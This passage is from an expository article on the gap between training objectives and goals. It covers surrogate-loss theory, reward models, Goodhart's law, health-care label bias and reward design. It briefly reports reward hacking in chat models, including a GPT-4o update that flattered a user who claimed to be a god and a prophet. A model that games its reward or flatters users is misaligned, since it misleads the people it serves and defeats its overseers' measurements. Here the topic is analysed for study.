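# Surrogate losses and alignment proxies: what can be proven about the gap between a training objective and its goal

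## Losses, targets, proxies and intentions

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its parameters to minimise or maximise a number computed from examples. Often that number is a substitute for the one the designers care about. A *surrogate loss* is a function that a learning algorithm minimises in place of another function, usually because the other is too hard to minimise. Statisticians worked out much of the theory of surrogate losses in the 2000s. An *alignment proxy* is a measure, such as a model of human approval or a suite of software tests, that engineers optimise in place of what they want from an AI system. The two practices are similar, but mathematicians can prove much more about surrogate losses than about alignment proxies.

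### The spam filter

Take a filter that reads an email $x$ and outputs a score $f(x)$, positive for spam and negative for wanted mail. Write the correct label $y$ as $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for wanted mail. The product $m = y f(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong. A *loss* is a function that turns a prediction and a correct label into a penalty. The mail provider wants few errors, and the loss that counts errors is the 0–1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one. The training software usually minimises something else, the logistic loss:

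$$\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$$

The loss is 0.18 for a confident correct answer ($m = 2$), 1 for an undecided one ($m = 0$), and 3.07 for a confident mistake ($m = -2$).

*Risk* is the average of a loss over the whole distribution of emails, including future ones. Under the 0–1 loss, it is the probability of a misclassification. No filter can bring this risk to zero if the same text deserves different labels. If three in ten recipients of a newsletter regard it as spam and the filter sees only the text, the best it can do is deliver the newsletter to everyone and be wrong 30% of the time. *Regret*, or excess risk, is a filter's risk minus the lowest risk that any function could achieve. A filter that blocks the newsletter for everyone is wrong 70% of the time, so its regret on this message is 40 percentage points. The logistic loss has its own risk, lowest risk and regret, defined the same way.

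In this vocabulary, the 0–1 loss is the *target loss*, the formally defined function that the provider wants to do well on, and the logistic loss is the surrogate. In *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026), the two have the same mathematical type, since each takes a classifier, an input and a label and returns a real number.

Logistic loss and error rate can still rank two filters in opposite orders. Suppose filter A classifies ten emails correctly, each with a margin of 0.1, while filter B gets nine right with a margin of 2 and one wrong with a margin of −2. A makes no errors and B makes one, yet A's average logistic loss is 0.93 and B's is 0.47. Minimizing logistic loss over just these two filters would therefore select B, the one with more errors. The reversal disappears if training can also rescale the scores, because multiplying A's scores by twenty lowers its average loss to 0.18. Whether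 minimizing a surrogate selects the wrong filter thus depends on which other filters the training procedure can reach.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) names two usual obstacles to minimising the target loss directly: it is computationally hard to optimise, or it lacks properties such as smoothness that optimisation algorithms need. The 0–1 loss has both problems. Its graph is a step, flat everywhere except at the jump, so a small change to the filter's parameters usually leaves the error count unchanged and gives gradient-based methods no slope to follow. The logistic loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so when the filter's score is linear in its parameters, there are no false minima in which an algorithm could get stuck. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) adds a statistical reason to use a surrogate. For some very rich classes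 of functions, it is possible to bound the risk of the function that minimises the surrogate on a sample, but not the risk of the function that minimises the error count.

Finding an accurate filter can be computationally hard even when the filter is simple. A linear filter adds up a weight for each feature of an email and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the rule "mentions a prize and has an attachment and comes from a stranger" labels 99% of the emails in a data set correctly. This rule is a special case of a linear filter, so a linear filter with 99% accuracy exists. Either always answering "spam" or always answering "not spam" is at least 50% accurate, but *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that finding a linear filter with even 51% accuracy is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe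 is false, no efficient algorithm can find one for every such data set.

This result covers the worst case. Real mail may be much easier to filter, and efficient methods exist when the mislabelled examples are random. But the result also limits surrogates, because minimising a convex loss over linear filters is efficient and so, unless P = NP, must return a filter little better than chance on some of these data sets. Any guarantee for a surrogate therefore needs conditions, including one on the set of classifiers that training chooses from.

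Bartlett and colleagues separate three sources of error in a trained classifier: the sample is finite, the class of functions may not contain a good one, and the algorithm minimised a surrogate. The *surrogate gap* is the shortfall on the target loss that remains after training has minimised the surrogate. A surrogate is *consistent* when driving its regret to zero also drives the target regret to zero, and calibration theorems prove this for the logistic loss, among others. Stronger results, called excess error bounds or surrogate regret bounds, bound the target regret in terms of the surrogate regret (*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, 2024).

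### A chat model trained on comparisons

The designers of a chat model have no equivalent of a set of emails labelled with the right answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (April 2022) explains that the company would have liked to optimise models like GPT-3 for how helpful their responses are and how accurate their claims are. Measuring either requires careful checking by a person, which is too slow and costly to do for every response in a training run. So engineers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train a *reward model*, a network that scores single responses, to predict those choices.

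The usual recipe, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in their survey, is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two responses, the model puts the probability that a person picks $a$ at

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising the logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores in place of the margin. Chat model training therefore uses the same surrogate loss as the spam filter.

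The chat model itself is the *policy*: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The *reference policy* is the same model before this training. Most recipes hold the two close together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

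where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The last term is the KL divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes each response than the reference policy did. In plain terms the training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes it, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The penalty has a practical motive. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses of a certain kind, and its scores for very different responses are extrapolation.

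A simpler way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The system draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference policy is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 nats for four samples and 3.2 nats for sixty-four, so the divergence grows very slowly with $n$. According to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples. Reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence with far less computation, so most heavy optimisation uses it instead of best-of-n.

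A reward model is one kind of *proxy*, a learned or hand-written measure that engineers optimise in place of something they want. Wang and colleagues also count two other common sources of reward as proxies: an AI judge that replaces people in making comparisons, and a program that checks answers, such as a set of unit tests for code. Unit tests are proxies even though each one gives a definite pass or fail, because engineers want code that works, and code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

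### Goodhart's law

What can go wrong is commonly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

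As a law it is loose. It gives no amount of pressure at which the collapse begins and no mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use the term Goodhart effect for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it, and they distinguish four variants:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy values also picks large errors.
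- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches states unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal moving together.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the causal structure that made the proxy informative, as when a teacher alters the grades.
- **Adversarial:** other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as spammers do when they reword a message to get past a filter.

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild in its simplest form. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A response that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, so higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Harder optimisation can make the results worse on average only through something this model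 leaves out.

Preference data that rewards support over accuracy can reinforce flattery in chat models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model replied with admiration to a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. Lambert distinguishes such failures from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. New data will expose overfitting. But if a policy has learned to score well on a reward model that measures the wrong thing, its new responses will still score highly, so detecting the problem requires measuring something other than the proxy.

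### Two gaps

The designers' *intention* is what they want from a system, independent of any formal definition. The *Goodhart gap* is the divergence between a proxy and the intention behind it that appears or grows when training optimises the proxy. In notation, it can look just like a surrogate gap. Wang and colleagues write $r^\star(x,y)$ for the true, unobserved objective and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward, and define the "proxy gap" as the difference between them. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise write the goal as a function that assigns a number to every state of the world.

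Writing $r^\star$ for helpfulness is convenient, but it hides the main difficulty by giving helpfulness a symbol and a type without defining its values. The 0–1 loss, by contrast, is a formula that anyone can compute for a given filter and labelled email. Mathematicians can therefore prove that low regret on the logistic loss forces low regret on the 0–1 loss, whatever the distribution of emails. They can also prove results that hold for any $r^\star$ within a given distance of the proxy, but applying those results to helpfulness requires separate evidence that helpfulness is within that distance.

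Researchers often get around this by studying cases where the target is available. The OpenAI post assumes access to the true objective, but acknowledges that human preferences can also miss what people care about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans to track *overoptimisation*, the stage at which further gains on the proxy come with losses on the target. A quantity that replaces an intention in this way is a *stand-in target*. The results apply to the stand-in, and extending them to the intention requires a further argument.

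One system can have both gaps. The chat model has a surrogate gap between two formulas, the logistic loss on comparisons and the share of comparisons that the reward model orders wrongly. It also has a Goodhart gap between the reward model's score and helpfulness. Closing the surrogate gap does little to close the Goodhart gap, because a reward model that ranked every pair of responses as the raters did would still reward flattery if the raters liked it.

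The spam filter also has a Goodhart gap, though textbooks seldom discuss it. Classification error is a good formal target, but it is also a proxy for what the mail provider's customers want. The 0–1 loss assigns the same penalty to filtering out a job offer as to letting through an advertisement, and no provider thinks these are equally bad. Some of the labels also come from people who reported a newsletter as spam after signing up for it. A consistency theorem covers only the step from logistic loss to classification error.

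Judging whether a training objective serves its purpose raises two questions, and both depend on whether anyone has written the target down. The first is whether consistency theory extends to alignment proxies. If a reward model's regret on its training loss goes to zero, does anything follow about how it ranks responses, or about a policy that then searches for responses unlike those in the comparisons? The second is what is lost when the target is only an intention. Some writers take seriously the possibility that no single true target exists.

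## Checking whether the target has been written down

To find out which gap a system has, write out the steps from what its designers want to the model they end up with, and look for the point where the formulas begin. Most systems have five stages:

intention → task definition or label → target loss → training loss → trained model

For the spam filter, the mail provider's intention is that customers receive the mail they want. To represent this in a database, the provider labels an email as spam if its recipient reported it. The target loss is the 0–1 loss, the training loss is the logistic loss, and the trained model is the filter produced by training on a finite number of emails with a finite amount of computation.

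Each link in this chain can fail while the others hold. The label is wrong when people report newsletters they signed up for, the target loss is wrong when it penalizes unequal mistakes equally, and the logistic loss can favour the wrong filter, as it did with filters A and B. Even a well-chosen loss yields a poor filter if the sample is small or the algorithm stops too early. Customers lose mail in all four cases, but the remedies differ. A million more reports would make up for a small sample, but they wouldn't fix the label, because people would still report newsletters they signed up for.

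In this chain, the surrogate gap arises after the target loss, where every stage has a formula. The Goodhart gap arises earlier, between the intention and the first formula.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, recommend that ethics reviewers examine each link in a similar chain and ask whether the weakest one changes what may be claimed for a system. They use "target" for what a study claims to predict, such as a patient's need for care, and insist that it is not interchangeable with the variable that represents it. Their target is therefore closer to an intention than to a target loss. Because usage varies this much between fields, a paper's definitions are a better guide to its meaning than the terms themselves.

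### Three tests

A target is written down, in the sense that a consistency theorem requires, if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

*Can someone compute the target for a given input and output?* Anyone given an email, the filter's answer and the correct label can compute the 0–1 loss. The label may be expensive to obtain, but that is a different problem from having no formula for the loss.

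One check is whether knowing the data distribution would determine which model is best. If we knew how often every possible email occurs and what share of its recipients regard it as spam, the spam filter with the fewest errors would be the one that gives each email its more common label, or either label in a tie. Regret makes sense only for a target with this property.

*Could a calculation settle a disputed case?* If two engineers disagree about which filter makes fewer errors on a labelled test set, they can count the errors. If they disagree about which of two chat responses is more helpful, they can collect more ratings, but those only show which response the raters chose.

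Any formula, including a reward model's score, passes all three tests, so the tests are useful only when applied to the quantity the claim is about. If a company claims that its training makes a model more helpful, the quantity to test is helpfulness.

### Five cases

| Case | Computable for a given input and output? | Does a known distribution fix the best model? | Could calculation settle a dispute? | Verdict |
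|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Yes, given the label | Yes | Yes | Written |
| Sparse task metric, with a hand-made dense reward in its place | Yes | Yes, given the rules of the environment | Yes | Written, though designers seldom prove that the replacement works |
| Outcome that is defined but costly to observe | Yes, once someone observes it | Yes | Yes, after measurement | Written, but available only for a sample |
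| Latent reward behind human choices | Only as an estimate | Yes, if the choice model is right | Only between people who accept the model | Defined under a model |
| Helpfulness | No | No | No | Intended only |

A *sparse* metric gives credit rarely, for example 1 when a robot reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. Training an algorithm on such a metric can be hard, so designers often substitute a *dense* reward that also gives credit for progress along the way. Adding these intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. Some forms of it provably leave the best policy unchanged, but designers mostly rely on trial and error.

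Whether a biopsy would find cancer is an example of an outcome that is expensive to observe. A model that predicts this from scans has an exactly defined error rate, but each label requires a medical procedure. A hospital may instead train the model on recorded diagnoses, which depend on who was tested. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a label may reflect undertesting rather than disease. Investigators can check for this by paying for biopsies on a random sample of patients.

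Models such as Bradley–Terry assume that people's choices depend on a hidden score for each response, called the latent reward. If the assumed link between scores and choices is correct, how often people choose each response over each of the others determines the differences between scores. Otherwise, fitting the model still produces numbers, but there may be no latent reward for them to estimate.

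Even a complete record of every conversation and rating would not determine how much pleasing a user today should count toward helpfulness compared with leaving a user better informed next month.

The result of this check doesn't depend on whether a person wrote the measure or a network learned it. The dense reward for a robot is written by hand, and it stands in for an exactly defined metric. A network that learned to predict biopsy results also has a written target, and statisticians can bound its error on further patients from the same population. A forty-item rubric for helpfulness is written by hand too, but the helpfulness it stands for has no definition.

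### Health-care cost as a proxy for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to score patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The study has since become a teaching case, and Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it in full for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Unlike most outside researchers, Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

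The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme, so health systems assume that those with the greatest needs benefit most. The manufacturer then replaced need with total medical cost over the coming year, which insurance claims record for everyone. Before any model was fitted, the label was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

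Obermeyer and colleagues studied all primary care patients in certain insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions is a crude measure of health, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that the Black patients were sicker.

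A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which are unavailable when a prediction is made, it is better evidence of the size of the disparity than of what a new algorithm could achieve.

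The score was about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients as a prediction of cost, so poor fitting does not explain the result. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other likely causes of this gap, including transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

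A perfect predictor of cost would have the same bias. More data or a better surrogate loss would have made the algorithm better at predicting cost, but not at predicting need. Even if a consistency theorem held for the fitting loss, the programme would still have passed over the same patients.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome. The top 3% of patients by predicted total cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, and 14.1% of them were Black. The top 3% by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions, and 26.7% were Black. When the label was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, 21.0% of the top 3% were Black. All three predictors predicted one another's outcomes reasonably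 well, so ordinary accuracy figures would have done little to show how much the choice of label mattered.

Doctors did not make up for the problem with the label either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the sample, predictors and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the researchers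 measured it in chronic conditions and the new label moved the algorithm towards health. Need still has no formula. The researchers say that health has no single precise measure, so a count of conditions is a stand-in target, though a better one than cost.

Later work has mostly tried to catch bad labels earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* introduces a method called AEquity and tests it on the same three labels. The paper reports that 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, are enough to identify the least biased label. However, the method compares only labels that someone has already thought of and recorded. *Risk scores, label bias,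 and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine which risk factors a model should include when its label is biased. Adebamowo and colleagues raise the ethical question of whether a construct is the right one to base decisions on, even if a variable measures it well.

### Experts who tune rewards by hand

The health-care algorithm fitted its label well, but the label was wrong. In Booth, Knox and colleagues' *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), the task was defined exactly, and the problem arose in designing a reward for it. The researchers surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. To study the effects of this practice, they used Hungry Thirsty, a simulated grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it is not thirsty,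 and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

That score passes all three tests. It corresponds to a reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The designer instead writes a reward with four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and offered a bonus to those with the ten best agents. The participants, from four US research universities, were mostly doctoral students, but seven were advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth qualified as an expert. Because the target was written down, the researchers could check each reward by calculation. They computed one near-optimal policy for the participant's reward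 and another for the true score, then compared how the two scored in every placement of food and water. In the easier placements, 83% of the rewards were valid. Only 47% remained valid when food and water were in opposite corners, so more than half of the participants had submitted a reward that did not encode the task.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how people thought about reward. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each one was and assigned numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking is plausible, but an agent maximises the *sum* of rewards over time. It can keep collecting 0.3 per step at the water, while a trip to the food risks several steps at −1.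 The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay and drink for ever, which leaves the agent hungry.

Valid rewards could also fail during training. The researchers took 107 rewards that participants had tried and that encoded the task in at least the easier placements, and trained four algorithms on each. With one reward, DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 per episode, while A2C managed 107 steps in total. The difference was smaller in thirty further runs but still statistically significant. For most pairs of algorithms, the ranking of rewards under one was nearly unrelated to the ranking under the other. A reward's success with one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it describes the task well.

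The researchers also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure is less reliable than the 53%. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and discarded beat their final one by 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per episode, on any of three standard algorithms. The test also did not account for which algorithm the participant had chosen.

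Much of the tuning was unnecessary. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse score, yet 97% of participants added other rewards. In the larger experiment with 107 rewards, the score was the best reward for two of the four algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn, which keeps the target separate from its surrogate. Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf and colleagues (2023) offer eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward without considering the algorithm that will optimise it. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compare how well people without AI expertise can direct a system by stating goals and by assigning rewards.

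The study covers one toy world and notes that its method needs a task metric to compare against. In many applications, specifying that metric is the hard part.

### The "true objective"

Booth and colleagues call their score in Hungry Thirsty the true performance metric. This is harmless because the researchers invented the task and wanted nothing from the agent beyond the score. Calling a score "true" is riskier when the formula is meant to capture some further goal. A common mistake is to treat the defined quantity closest to that goal as the true objective. Health-care analysts did something similar with cost. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. That standard would reveal little wrong with the algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients.

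*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) is about aligning language models with human intent. It describes the usual training losses as surrogates for "the true objective", meaning the 0–1 pairwise ranking loss, which counts the human comparisons that a model orders wrongly. This loss passes all three tests for a target loss, so the paper's theorem about when training on a surrogate controls ranking error relates one formula to another.

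But choosing this loss settles questions that the designers may not have considered. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a breezy summary of a medical report and 40% prefer a technical one. If the model sees only the report, it minimizes ranking error by scoring the breezy summary higher for everyone, including doctors. The loss also gives a ranking mistake about tone the same weight as one about a wrong dosage. Mohri and Zhong state that they assume a ground truth, and they leave the aggregation of conflicting preferences to other research. The phrase "ground truth" might still affect what a reader concludes, although their mathematics does not depend on it.

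The remedy is to say in the claim what the formula measures. "Training minimises the true objective" becomes "training minimises the share of pairs that the model orders differently from these raters". Whether anyone wanted that from the model is then a separate question.

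## Proving that a chosen loss serves a written target

The 0–1 loss and the logistic loss are both formulas, so a proof can settle whether minimising the second also minimises the first. Bartlett and colleagues settled the question for every non-negative loss that depends only on the margin. Write $R(f)$ for the error rate of a filter $f$ and $R^*$ for the lowest error rate that any function could achieve. Write $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ for the same two quantities under a surrogate loss $\phi$. Their theorem is that

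$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

for every filter and every distribution of emails. The target regret is inside the brackets on the left, and the surrogate regret is on the right. The function $\psi$ depends only on the surrogate loss, and for the common losses it has a short formula. If $\psi$ is zero only at zero, a surrogate regret close to zero forces the target regret close to zero as well, which is what consistency means.

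### One email at a time

The proof starts with a single email. Let $\eta$ be the share of recipients who regard it as spam, so that $\eta = 0.3$ for the newsletter in the earlier example, and let $\alpha$ be the filter's score. The average surrogate loss on this email is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

$C^*(\eta)$ is the lowest value of this average, and $C^-(\eta)$ is the lowest value when the score must be zero or have the wrong sign. For the newsletter the wrong sign is positive, because most recipients want it. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if $C^-(\eta)$ is greater than $C^*(\eta)$ for every $\eta$ except one half, where neither answer is better. With such a loss, a filter can never get the lowest average loss on an email while giving the wrong answer.

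AdaBoost, a classification algorithm, minimises the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. On the newsletter this loss averages $0.3e^{-\alpha} + 0.7e^{\alpha}$, which has a minimum of 0.9165 at a score of about −0.42. Among scores of zero and above, the lowest loss is exactly 1, at a score of zero. A filter that blocks the newsletter therefore has a surrogate regret of at least 0.0835 on it.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. This is because the slope of $C_\eta$ at zero is $(2\eta - 1)\phi'(0)$. If fewer than half of the recipients regard an email as spam, both factors are negative and the slope is positive, so moving the score below zero reduces the loss. Because $C_\eta$ is convex, every positive score has a higher loss than zero does.

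A kink at zero can break this, even if the loss is strictly convex and always decreasing. One of their examples is a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for margins up to zero and $e^{-m}$ above it. For an email that 40% of recipients regard as spam, the average loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, where it equals 1. A score of +0.01 wrongly blocks the email but raises the average loss only to about 1.008. As a positive score moves closer to zero, the surrogate regret becomes arbitrarily small, while the target regret stays at 20 percentage points.

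### From one email to every distribution

On a single email, the target regret is zero if the filter gives the more common label and $|2\eta - 1|$ if it gives the other one. For the newsletter that is 0.4, or 40 percentage points, as before. The surrogate regret of a wrong answer is at least $C^-(\eta) - C^*(\eta)$, and for a convex calibrated loss this difference is $\psi$ evaluated at $|2\eta - 1|$:

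$$\psi(z) = \phi(0) - C^*\!\left(\tfrac{1+z}{2}\right)$$

(If the loss is not convex, the difference may not be a convex function of $z$. In that case $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds it.) So whenever the filter is wrong about an email, $\psi$ of the target regret is at most the surrogate regret. The same holds when the filter is right, because the target regret is then zero, $\psi(0) = 0$, and surrogate regret is never negative.

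Since $\psi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that $\psi$ of an average is no larger than the average of $\psi$. Averaging the email-by-email inequality over all emails therefore gives the theorem.

A distribution of emails consists of how often each email occurs and the share $\eta$ of its recipients who regard it as spam. The first part of the argument holds at every value of $\eta$, and Jensen's inequality holds for any frequencies, so the proof needs no assumptions about the distribution. The pointwise condition is also necessary. If a loss fails it at some $\eta$, we can consider a distribution with all its probability on one email with that $\eta$. Some sequence of filters then has surrogate regret that goes to zero, even though every filter in the sequence gives the wrong answer.

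The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. For any $r$ from 0 to 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a filter with target regret exactly $r$ and surrogate regret arbitrarily close to $\psi(r)$.

But the theorem only gives an upper limit on target regret, so it doesn't rank filters. Take filters A and B from the earlier example, with average logistic losses of 0.93 and 0.47. If their ten emails are the whole distribution, the theorem limits A's target regret to 0.98 and B's to 0.76. Both limits are correct, but B's is lower even though A is the filter that makes no errors.

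### What a surrogate regret of 0.02 guarantees

Suppose training has brought the surrogate regret down to 0.02. Solving $\psi(z) = 0.02$ gives the largest target regret that is still possible.

| Loss | Penalty at margin $m$ | $\psi(z)$ | Largest target regret | Largest target regret if no email is more evenly split than 30–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | $z$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
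| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1-m)^2$ | $z^2$ | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$ | $\tfrac{1+z}{2}\log_2(1+z) + \tfrac{1-z}{2}\log_2(1-z)$ | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-z^2}$ | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, the filter is at most 2 percentage points worse than the best possible filter, but with the exponential loss, the same number means it could be as much as 20 points worse.

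The difference comes from emails on which recipients are almost evenly divided. For these, the best score under a smooth loss is close to zero, and the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so crossing to the wrong side of zero raises the loss very little. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* proves that this increase shrinks with the square of the imbalance for every convex margin loss that is smooth enough and has a positive second derivative at zero. Target regret can therefore be as large as a constant times the square root of surrogate regret, and cutting the bound on target regret by a factor of ten requires cutting surrogate regret by a factor of a hundred. For the hinge loss, which consists of straight lines, the bound shrinks in proportion to surrogate regret.

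The square root disappears if there are no near-ties. Zhong derives this under Massart's noise condition, which requires every email's $\eta$ to be at least some fixed distance from one half. In the last column of the table, that distance is 0.2, so the newsletter's $\eta$ is as close to one half as the condition allows. The bound for the exponential loss then falls by about half.

This does not make the hinge loss the best choice in practice, because each surrogate regret is measured in the units of its own loss, and an algorithm that reaches a regret of 0.02 on one loss may need far more data or time to reach it on another. The sigmoid loss, $1 - \tanh(km)$ for a positive constant $k$, has the same $\psi$ as the hinge loss and therefore an equally good guarantee, but it is not convex, so it lacks the computational advantage that usually motivates a surrogate.

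### Three premises

The proof depends on three things that are easy to take for granted with a spam filter.

The target has to be a function, because the proof can't compare anything with target regret without a formula for it. Under the 0–1 loss, the regret from predicting the less likely label is $|2\eta - 1|$.

Both regrets must also be averages over the same distribution. The theorem holds for every distribution, but a surrogate regret measured on one doesn't bound the target regret on another. Suppose a filter handles all mail perfectly except for one kind of phishing email. Every recipient regards these emails as spam, but the filter gives them a score of zero and lets them through. Under the hinge loss, each one adds 1 to both regrets before averaging. If they make up 2% of the mail, both regrets are 0.02. If they rise to 40%, both regrets are 0.40, and the old measurement is too low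 by a factor of twenty, even though the theorem still holds. People deliberately cause this kind of shift when they optimise a policy against a reward model.

Finally, the class of models has to be rich enough to bring the surrogate regret close to zero. $C^*(\eta)$ is the loss at the best score for one email, and a filter can reach it on all emails only if it can set each score independently. Bartlett and colleagues assume that $f$ may be any measurable function, which in practice means any function. The inequality still holds for a linear filter, but even the best linear filter may have surrogate regret far above zero, and the bound may then allow almost any error rate.

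### When the class of models is restricted

A weaker standard compares a filter only with the best filter in its own class. When that class is restricted, minimizing a calibrated loss may not produce even that best filter.

Consider a filter that counts the links in an email and multiplies the count by a single weight $w$. In the mail it sees, 90% of messages are spam with one link and 10% are wanted newsletters with ten links. A positive weight blocks everything and is wrong 10% of the time. A negative weight delivers everything and is wrong 90% of the time. The average hinge loss is

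$$0.9\max(0, 1-w) + 0.1\max(0, 1+10w)$$

and its lowest value is 0.99, at $w = -0.1$. Minimising the hinge loss perfectly, with unlimited data, selects the filter with 90% errors. The newsletters are few, but with ten links each they have ten times the leverage on $w$.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced bounds that take the class into account. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class, and let $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ and $R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H})$ be the lowest target and surrogate risks within it. An *H-consistency bound* has the form

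$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M(\mathcal{H}) \le \Gamma\big(R_\phi(h) - R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\phi(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

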